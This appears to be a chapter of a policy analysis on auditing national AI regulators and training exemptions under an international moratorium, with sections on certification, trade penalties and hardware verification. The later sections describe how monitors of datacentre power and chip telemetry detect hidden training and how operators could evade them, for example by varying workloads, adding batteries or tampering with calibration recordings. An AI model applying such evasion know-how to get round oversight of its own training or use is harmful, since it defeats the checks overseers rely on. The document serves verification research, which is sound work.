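The FATF criticised the American ownership exemption but left any penalty to banks and other governments, and the United States suffered little as a result. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Trager, Harack and colleagues, proposed a system for AI in which members would have to impose the penalty. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries whose AI regulation met international standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products that depend on AI from uncertified ones, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips.

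### What the organisation would certify

The IAIO would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own laws), not companies or AI models. It would check whether a jurisdiction had written the international standards into its law and whether its regulator could reliably enforce them. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to check how well the rules work in practice as well as what they say, as the FATF does.

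The proposal leaves the standards to negotiation but outlines one version. A developer would need a licence for any training run above a set size, for example 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have to tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware. Companies that train large models would need a separate licence, as would data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

Data centre operators would have to account for every chip they bought, turn away unlicensed projects and report customers who trained frontier models. An auditor could then compare a laboratory's description of a training run with the operator's records, much as ICAO could compare Russia's aircraft register with those of Ireland and Bermuda. The comparison would be much less useful if the laboratory owned the data centre, because both sets of records would then be its own.

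These are minimum standards for a growing industry, not a moratorium. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas a regulator certified by the IAIO could license them routinely. State A's safety research project, at five times that size, would not need an exemption under the IAIO's standards. A moratorium treaty could still use certification by limiting it to regulators that refuse every run above the limit unless it meets the treaty's conditions for an exemption.

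The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues left these out because they expected arms control to be slow and companies to build most advanced systems. This would be a serious gap under a moratorium, because the IAIO would have no right to ask about A's exempted project if A moved it into a defence laboratory.

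Trager and colleagues cite the record of the older systems as evidence that their own would be feasible. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 although airlines carried far more passengers, and 76% of countries complied with the FATF's 40 Recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Both figures are weak evidence, because aircraft also improved and compliance with the Recommendations is not a measure of results.

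### Trade restrictions as the penalty

ICAO can't ground an airline, but other governments can turn its flights away, as some did with Thai airlines in 2015. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, also audits governments. If a country falls short of important standards, foreign ports may detain its ships or refuse them entry. Trager and colleagues want to use trade to enforce AI audits in the same way.

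Their import ban would apply to goods "whose supply chains embody AI" from uncertified jurisdictions, which could cover a very wide range of products. If a carmaker's engineers used a chatbot from an uncertified country to write braking software, the finished car would arguably fall under the ban, but customs officers could not detect this by inspecting the car. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products. A ban on the uncertified country's AI models themselves would be easier to enforce but would hurt that country less.

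Governments could restrict chips more easily, because so few companies make them. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of dual-use nuclear equipment under export control. But a chip ban mainly limits future training. It would do little about a model A had already trained under an improper exemption, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

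World trade rules would probably permit such restrictions, because they contain exceptions for measures that protect life, health or national security. Trager and colleagues think controls based on agreed international standards would likely qualify if they reduced the risks from AI. A government might also have to show that no milder measure was reasonably available, which could be difficult if it had banned thousands of products because a foreign regulator wrongly approved one training run.

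### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Countries often fail to punish a treaty violation because punishment costs them trade, and each hopes the others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would make every member write the trade restrictions into its own law as a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country could then lose its own certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets.

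Suppose country C does $22 billion of trade a year in AI products and chips with the other members, and one of them loses its certificate. The table shows how much of this trade C keeps, assuming the remaining members always enforce the rules.

| C's trade with the excluded member | Is enforcement a condition of certification? | C ignores the exclusion | C enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | No | $22 billion | $20 billion |
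| $2 billion | Yes | $2 billion | $20 billion |
| $15 billion | No | $22 billion | $7 billion |
| $15 billion | Yes | $15 billion | $7 billion |

If the excluded member is a small trading partner, the condition reverses C's incentive, so C enforces the exclusion. If it is a very large one, C does better to keep that partner and lose all the others. Other members would face the same choice and might leave together. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key state could set off a cascade of departures that would weaken the agreement or end it. They also expect the strict version to need more political will at the start, though they report that similar requirements have worked in parts of maritime regulation.

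The condition has no effect until the IAIO refuses or withdraws a certificate. A government that doesn't want to act against a violator can ignore the finding under an ordinary agreement, but under this one it would have to prevent the finding, so lobbying would start earlier and concentrate on the IAIO. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. Those countries might not join otherwise, but the seats would give them a say in whether they kept their own certificates.

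A government could also weaken its trade law after certification. A trade ministry with an exemption clause like the US Treasury's could exempt imports from an ally. The IAIO would have to audit exemptions from the trade penalty as well as from the rule.

### Protecting technical secrets

An inspector who learns enough about a training run to judge its risks may also learn how to repeat it. Trager and colleagues therefore propose keeping international staff away from the leading companies. National regulators would examine the companies' models and methods, and the IAIO would examine the regulators. Each national regulator would serve as a "firewall" between the companies' secrets and foreign officials.

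Secrets could still leak through the standards. Suppose an American laboratory discovers an algorithm that cuts the computing power needed to train a model from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²³. The licensing threshold should then fall, but if the American government asks for a lower one, it reveals to its rivals that such an algorithm exists. Regulators could estimate the gain without seeing the algorithm by comparing the computing power used for each model with its test scores. The IAIO could also consider standards that a country recommends without giving technical reasons, although other governments would have less reason to accept them.

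The IAEA has dealt with a similar problem. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, it began to consider information from national intelligence services. It let only a few staff see this material, made them sign nondisclosure agreements and kept its own means of checking what governments told it. State B could use such a channel to report a suspicious training run in State A without revealing how it knew.

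The firewall is a serious drawback for B, because B doubts A's regulator in the first place. If only that regulator can examine the training run, the auditors have to rely on its account. They could confirm that the regulator had analysed the application, but they might not see enough of the analysis to judge whether the project needed so much computing power.

### When outsiders could monitor companies

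Trager and colleagues allow international monitoring of companies in some cases. A country that could not afford its own technical agency could ask the IAIO to monitor its AI companies, though the country would impose any penalties itself. Some countries might do this to get certified sooner, and it would also give other countries some assurance. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, once compared international inspection to having a lift company check a lift, which more people would trust than a check by the owner of the house.

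Trager and colleagues expect the United States and China to build capable regulators of their own, so large countries like these would be unlikely to ask the International AI Organization (IAIO) to inspect their companies. The IAIO would then have direct evidence mainly about companies in smaller countries, and those companies worry rivals least.

Members could put pressure on a larger country by making monitoring a condition of buying chips or selling AI products. Trager and colleagues warn that this would be controversial because it extends one country's rules into another's territory. They also warn that an ordinary certificate would lose value if it no longer guaranteed access to markets. They suggest that a government could also run its own checks on foreign regulators, as the American FAA does in aviation. The FAA can make these visits because foreign airlines want to fly to the United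 States. B could try the same with A, but it would need to control something that A wanted just as much.

### Excluding the United States or China

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests starting with a few major players. If those included the United States or China, they could put real pressure on smaller countries, but it is much less clear who could put pressure on the United States or China.

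If the United States lost its certificate over an improper exemption, the other members would have to give up products made with many of the world's best AI models, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off their supply of American chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so in theory the Taiwanese and Dutch governments could stop American computing power from growing. But Taiwan relies on American military support and would be very unlikely to risk losing it over one exemption.

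In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5, a ban that the Brennan Center (2026), an American legal institute, called chaotic. Any country that tried to exclude the United States could expect to lose access to American AI in a similar way.

The United States already restricts which chips China can buy. That would make it easier to cut China off entirely, but it also weakens the threat of a ban.

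An import ban on Chinese AI would be hard to enforce because Chinese companies give many of their models away. They publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that China gives away the weights to sell the technology around them and make customers dependent. A ban would cost Chinese companies some of those sales, but foreign businesses would have to find and replace every Chinese model in their products.

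Third countries would therefore lose a lot by excluding either power, and they would be doing so partly to protect the other's interests. A smaller penalty might be more credible. Members could refuse only the model trained under the disputed exemption and any services based on it. This would remove much of the commercial reward for an improper exemption, though A could still use the model for military purposes or to speed up its own research.

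### Criticism and competing plans

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had earlier proposed an organisation with the same name as Trager and colleagues'. It argued that strong collective enforcement would probably prove indispensable, because AI would shift the balance of power and tempt countries to cheat. But it considered such enforcement politically out of reach until governments agreed on the organisation's purpose, membership and general direction. Trager and colleagues partly avoid this obstacle by relying on national trade laws instead of a powerful international authority, though governments would still have to agree to pass those laws.

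Belfield prefers an agency modelled on the IAEA that would monitor companies and data centres. Belfield argues that the IAEA is backed by the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, while ICAO, the IMO and the FATF have no non-proliferation regime behind them. Belfield would create a similar regime for AI by letting only countries that follow the agency's safeguards import the most advanced chips. The two plans are closer than this contrast suggests, since Trager and colleagues also allow chip controls, and Belfield places both plans on a spectrum. However, Belfield's agency could eventually send auditors into data centres, and B needs evidence from those audits to learn what A's laboratory trained.

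Microsoft, which employed two of Trager's co-authors, later published *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of ICAO, the IAEA, the FATF and other bodies. The collection concluded that asking which functions AI governance needs is more useful than asking which institution it should copy. This is good advice for a moratorium, under which one body could audit regulators and another could inspect data centres, without either having to decide on penalties.

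Some of the necessary technology is also not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as chips that meter their own use and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Trager and colleagues similarly assume that regulators will be able to check that a licensed project ran on the hardware it declared.

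Researchers have paid less attention to checking the regulators. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, expressly leaves out how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement. It also leaves out what should happen after someone detects a violation. The IAIO would have to solve both problems.

### What there would be to audit in late 2026

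An auditor would have trouble finding a US AI regulator to audit in late 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It told security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and a framework through which developers could voluntarily submit unreleased models, according to Reddy in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security, an American law and policy site, argued that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no basis in statute.

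Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and reportedly got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The think tank leans left and is a harsh critic of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its view. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

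The government finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question that would matter a great deal to an international auditor.

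The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce the key ones despite an agreement in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 60 pages it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Protect Democracy had also asked for the framework's legal basis and the names of the "trusted partners" under it. An auditor of exemptions would start with the same requests.

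Officials could show auditors documents that they keep from the public, so this secrecy would not rule out an audit. But if they withheld the documents from auditors too, a body that followed ICAO's "show me" rule would have to mark most of its questions unsatisfactory.

The framework already includes an exemption. The White House planned to leave out lower-cost open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in August. Without the framework's text, other governments can't tell how officials measure a model's cost or whether they check a developer's figures.

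The United States has hardly any published AI rules, yet it took two of the world's most powerful models off the market with a single decision. Its interventions have concerned the release of finished models, but a moratorium would need an agency that could refuse permission to train them.

Many other countries have less power over developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identified nine dedicated AI regulators and found that five of them, including those of Britain, Canada and India, had no enforcement powers, nor did any of the AI safety institutes it examined. It also found that authorities were least likely to detect violations of the strictest prohibitions, which are the most relevant to an international agreement.

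If the IAIO applied demanding standards to these countries, few would qualify, and a trade ban on the rest would be absurd. The IAIO would probably have to start with low standards and raise them, so its early certificates would be poor evidence for B.

Auditors would have more to examine in the European Union. Its AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine the companies. But the Act mainly governs models that companies put on the European market, and it excludes military uses and models developed solely for scientific research. A's project, which was supposed to be safety research in a closed building, could fall outside the Act.

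China has had rules for generative AI services since August 2023 and is planning broader legislation. In November 2026, its economic planning agency promised to speed up that work and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported. Those standards would presumably cover training, so the law might give auditors more to examine than the American framework does. Auditors would want to know which agency could approve an exception and whether a party or government body could overrule it.

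On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could mean tests of models, inspections of companies or audits of regulators, and only audits would show one country much about how another grants exemptions. Britain would have to strengthen its own system before it could pass an audit, since its AI Security Institute has no power to stop a training run.

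## What an audit would have to show about AI training exemptions

State B can't decide what an audit should check until it has some idea why A's government might break the moratorium. Treaty scholars have two main explanations for why states break agreements, and the two call for quite different audits.

### Inability and temptation

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments rarely set out to break a treaty. They attribute most apparent violations to vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, and the time that large economic changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't comply without technical help. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove that states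 generally keep their agreements, but they assume it because doing so directs attention to problems that diplomats can fix.

If Chayes and Chayes are right about A, auditors should look for faults like those ICAO finds in aviation exemptions, such as untrained examiners and missing criteria, and help A correct them. Many countries would benefit from this help. But the United States and China could hire enough examiners if they wanted to, and refusing a permit takes less administrative skill than cutting pollution from millions of cars. Chayes and Chayes point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

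Vague wording could cause trouble even between capable states. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted tests of their components. The Defense Department set up a legal unit, nominally independent of the missile defence programme, to check each planned test against detailed rules. The unit cleared tests when the equipment lacked the power, or some other feature, needed to work as a real component. Chayes and Chayes think it applied its rules conscientiously. But the government had classified the rules, no Soviet lawyer had seen them, and outsiders might not have been able to observe the features that made a test permissible. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

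B would be in the Soviet position. Even if A's regulator applied an honest definition of "safety research" to every application, B would have no reason to accept the results without having agreed to that definition. The treaty would have to set out the grounds for an exemption, and auditors would have to judge A's decisions by the treaty's wording instead of A's.

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states' record of complying with treaties looks good mainly because most treaties require little of them. The paper compares relying on that record to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes without asking how hard the music was. It calls an agreement "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat. To deter a violation,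 the penalty must be at least as large as the violator's gain, regardless of how much the victim lost.

Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. But even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, so some agreements can't be enforced by any available penalty. A moratorium that banned training runs the leading laboratories already carry out would be very deep. If an exempted run let A close a gap of several months with its main competitor, A might gain more than other states were willing to take away. And if auditors caught only half of all improper exemptions, the penalty would have to be twice the gain.

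Chayes and Chayes put more faith in openness, because a government that expects to be found out expects to gain less by cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that openness works when a penalty follows, and cite oil tankers as an example. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, with little success. They then required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The new rule was also easier to check, since an inspector can look at a tank at any time but has to catch a discharge as it happens. An exemption should also have conditions that are easy to check, such as a named building and a fixed number of chips.

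Since B can't know in advance whether A is struggling or cheating, it needs an audit that a cheating government would probably fail.

### Whether reviews change what governments do

A public review might embarrass a government into behaving better, even without a formal penalty. This is hard to test because the governments that attract scrutiny are often already misbehaving. Schmidt (2025), in *International Monitoring and Domestic Accountability*, addressed this problem by studying the UN Human Rights Council's reviews of every member state's human rights record. In 2007 the Council drew lots, with some exceptions, to set the order of the reviews, so Schmidt could compare states under review in a given year with similar states that had not yet been reviewed.

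Governments under review were more likely to start prosecuting officials for past abuses and to grant amnesties to political opponents. They were less likely to set up truth commissions, which might have uncovered new evidence against them. Schmidt found no change in the abuse itself, and concludes that governments respond to monitoring with visible reforms while trying to hide future violations.

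The finding on truth commissions is based on only 34 commissions. Schmidt also measured effects in the year of the review, which may be too soon for abuse to fall. Still, the pattern is plausible for an AI regulator. Before an audit, A might well publish stricter criteria for exemptions and take more care to keep ministers' instructions out of the files.

### How much a clean report should reassure a rival

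The value of a passed audit as evidence depends on how often a dishonest regulator would also pass. The figures in the next three calculations are invented.

Suppose B thinks A's regulator is 60% likely to be honest, and honest regulators pass the audit 95% of the time. Out of 100 regulators like A's, 60 are honest and 57 of those pass. If dishonest regulators pass 70% of the time, 28 of the other 40 also pass. Of the 85 that pass, 57 are honest, so a pass raises B's confidence from 60% to only 67%. If dishonest regulators pass only 10% of the time, four of the 40 pass, and a pass raises B's confidence to 93%.

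| Honest regulators that pass | Dishonest regulators that pass | Chance of honesty after a pass | Chance of honesty after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | 67% | 20% |
| 95% | 10% | 93% | 8% |
| 60% | 10% | 90% | 40% |

The last row describes an audit so strict that many honest regulators fail, perhaps because they can't produce every document on time. A pass is still reassuring, but two out of five regulators that fail are honest, so B would often punish the wrong government.

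Repeating a weak audit doesn't help much. If dishonest regulators pass 70% of the time, a second passing result would raise B's confidence only to about 73%, even if the two results were independent. They probably wouldn't be independent, because a regulator that has deceived one audit team has learned how to deceive the next.

ICAO's audits are probably closer to the first row when a capable regulator is following improper orders, as Russia's was in 2022. To get closer to the second row, auditors would have to examine individual decisions, because those are what honest and dishonest regulators do differently.

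### How many files to read, and when

ICAO's auditors read samples of files, which is sensible if a regulator has issued thousands of similar licences. Exemptions from an AI moratorium would be much rarer, and a single improper one could matter a great deal.

Suppose a national regulator has granted 40 exemptions, two of them improper, and auditors pick ten files at random. The chance that they miss both improper ones is 30/40 × 29/39, or 56%, so they have only a 44% chance of finding at least one. Reading 20 files raises that chance to 76%. They would have to read 31 to reach 95%, so they might as well read all 40.

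This assumes that auditors recognise an improper exemption when they see it. If they recognise each one only half the time, reading all 40 files gives them a 75% chance of finding at least one, about the same as reading half the files with perfect judgement. B may therefore gain as much from skilled auditors as from letting auditors read more files.

Timing is a bigger problem. If auditors visited A every six years, the FATF's current interval, an improper approval granted at a random moment would go unreviewed for three years on average, but the training run might last only three months. The auditors would arrive before the run finished in about 4% of cases (three months out of 72). With annual audits this would rise to 25%. A government that knew the schedule could make an audit during the run much less likely by approving the project just after the auditors left.

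*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), gives another reason not to wait. It models a pause between two countries while the supply of computing power keeps growing. As the supply grows, a country that secretly resumes work can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In one example, the two countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but both are far below six years, so an agreement with a six-year audit cycle could collapse before its first audit.

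### A design for auditing exemptions

The calculations support an audit that covers every exemption and begins before training starts. A treaty could achieve this with four rules, and A's government would have some reason to resist each one.

**Auditors would read every exemption file.** A would reasonably object that the files contain technical secrets, because an application has to explain how the laboratory plans to train its model. The firewall that Trager and colleagues propose would hide those secrets from the auditors too. A better compromise would be to let the auditors read the files in A's offices without taking copies. The auditors could come from countries without a leading AI laboratory, and they would tell B only whether each exemption was proper and, if not, which treaty condition it failed. B would have to trust the auditors, so it should have a say in choosing them. The hardest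 part might be finding enough experts who understand frontier training and don't work for either side.

**A notifies its rivals before training starts.** The notice would give the project's purpose, location, maximum computing power, dates and conditions, and the exemption would take effect only after, say, 30 days. That could delay the result of a three-month run by a month. But the laboratory could use much of the time to prepare its data and test its code on a small scale, and the treaty could set a shorter period for runs just above the limit. B would have no veto, but it would have time to ask questions while the answers could still make a difference.

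Advance notice might also make exemptions less threatening, because B could respond to A's notice by proposing a similar project of its own under the same supervision. In Gan's example, the pause lasts until month 25.5 instead of 18.9 if the two countries carry out matching safety research that each can verify.

**B can demand a review at any time.** Nuclear inspections offer a precedent. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai notes that inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty carry out special inspections as well as routine ones. A would worry that a rival could demand one review after another to slow its research or learn what its laboratories were doing. The moratorium treaty could limit B to a few demands a year, require it to give reasons to the audit body, and set a maximum length for each visit. It could also make B pay part of the cost if the auditors found nothing, though a large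 charge would discourage B from acting on reasonable suspicions.

Without such a right, small doubts can go unanswered until they become large ones. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border. It was debatable whether these complied, but the United States did not react. The Soviet Union later built another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes report that some observers blamed the earlier American silence for the Krasnoyarsk radar.

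**A bad finding would suspend A's power to grant exemptions.** The suspension would begin automatically, without a majority vote, and last until auditors had checked the corrections. If the project in question was still running, it would stop too.

A could refuse to comply, as Russia has over its leased aircraft, and no international body could force the United States or China to shut down a data centre. But A's refusal would at least be public. After a suspension, every new approval would be an open breach, so A could no longer pass off an improper exemption as lawful. Governments reluctant to accuse A of lying about its research would find it easier to say that A had ignored a suspension.

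Suspending A's future exemptions may not be enough if A has already finished training the model, because A would keep everything it had gained. Downs and colleagues would expect such a weak penalty to fail. The treaty could let B train a comparable model under international supervision, which would cancel much of A's advantage without requiring a third country to impose sanctions. There would then be two models that the moratorium was supposed to prevent, so this should be a last resort. But knowing that B could do this would give A less reason to cheat.

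### What auditors can't find in a file

If nobody applies for an exemption for a project, the regulator has no file on it, and auditors could read all 40 of A's files without learning that the project exists. They might notice indirect signs, such as a laboratory whose staff have no apparent work. Scher and colleagues list secret state-backed projects in member countries among the ways their draft agreement might fail, and they find it hard to predict how well its safeguards would work.

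A laboratory can also lie in its application. It might say it will use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then use four times as much, or say it will train a model to study deception and then train it to break into computers. An honest regulator may believe the application and approve it for good reasons, and the regulator's file would be in order.

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships between the world wars, but Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced. Two American aircraft carriers converted from other ships weighed about 36,000 tons, although the limit for such conversions was 33,000. The announced figures complied with the treaty, so a reviewer would have had to measure the ships to find the violations.

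### Measuring what the chips do

Researchers have made much progress on the equivalent measurements for AI since 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) divides the work into three tasks: finding the computers, checking that known ones are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that tests of models are authentic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that a government would have to defeat several at once.

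*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that large data centres are hard to hide, partly because infrared cameras can spot the heat from undeclared ones. It also warns that training becomes harder to recognise if a developer spreads it across several providers.

Inspectors then have to work out what a known data centre is doing. Its owner may declare that the chips only run finished models for customers, which engineers call inference, while secretly training a new one. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm that inference normally lacks.

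Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to detect this rhythm with an ordinary power meter outside the owner's control. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. They also tried eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective, varying the amount of work between pauses, hid the training in up to 73% of observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, varying the work like this took roughly two to four times as much computing power to get the same result.

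These results are encouraging, but Kimpson and colleagues simulated the data centre and had to construct the pattern of inference themselves. An owner might also install batteries to smooth out the rhythm before it reached the meter. The day-long test had a false alarm rate of about one in 1,000, so inspectors watching 1,000 data centres would have to investigate roughly one innocent site a day, which seems manageable.

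Inspectors can get a clearer signal closer to the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports using readings from the chips' own sensors to identify training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. Detection fell to 43% against the most effective method of disguising training. B would also have to trust that A had not tampered with the sensors.

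Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, avoided that problem by clamping an external probe to a chip's power cable. Unlike earlier detectors, which had learned to recognise training from examples, Kimpson's learned what the owner's declared work looked like and raised an alarm at anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

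That experiment used a single chip and a tiny model. If the same false alarm rate held for each chip in a cluster of 100,000, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run would presumably trigger alarms on many chips at once, and inspectors could look for that pattern, but Kimpson did not test this.

The method is also easy to sabotage at the start, when inspectors record the declared work for later comparison. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no extra false alarms, so inspectors would have had no sign of the tampering. Inspectors would need to supervise the recordings and then test the monitor with their own training runs.

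### Checking an exempted run

Most of this research concerns sites where training is forbidden, but A's exempted laboratory has permission to train. A power meter would pick up the rhythm of the permitted run, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to determine from the signal which run produced it or how large that run is. Energy use would give B a rough estimate of the total computation, but only a weak limit on what a determined operator could do. A meter would be more useful for checking simple conditions, such as an expiry date. If the permit expired in June and the rhythm continued in July, B would have good reason to demand a review.

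Inspectors could check a laboratory's description of its training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of the calculation on their own chips. If the laboratory had told the truth about its code and data, the results should match. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a dishonest laboratory could blame a mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) removes that excuse for inference by predicting the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip. Nobody seems to have shown the same for a frontier training run, which involves far more chips working together. The inspectors would also need the laboratory's code and data, the secrets A most wants to protect.

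A's permit requires the model to stay inside one building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, even at sites with 100,000 chips or more. This would make sending the model out over the network much harder. But the device is designed around data centres that serve customers. It also can't detect a hidden transmitter or an employee who walks out with a disk, so guards and searches would have to deal with those.

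Instruments help least in judging whether a project deserved an exemption. Scher and Thiergart explain that an ideal agreement might judge each project by the evidence that it was safe, but the science is too immature, so they use computing power as a substitute. A regulator that grants an exemption has to make the harder judgement anyway. A power meter may give identical readings for two runs that use the same chips for the same number of days, even if one is meant to study deception and the other to train a model that is better at hacking.

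The project's discoveries could matter as much as its model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms if an agreement controlled only computing power. A's laboratory might delete its model on time, as the permit required, but keep a training method that made every later model cheaper to train. Auditors should therefore check whether the permit restricts how the laboratory may use its discoveries, although researchers would still remember them.

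On questions of purpose, B would have to rely on the file and on people who knew what had happened. Baker, Kulp and colleagues include whistleblower programmes among their checks, and these may be the only way to learn that a minister had ordered an approval by telephone. An examiner in A who reported this would be taking a serious risk. The treaty could give examiners a private channel to the auditors and ban A from punishing them for using it, but A's own courts would have to enforce that ban.
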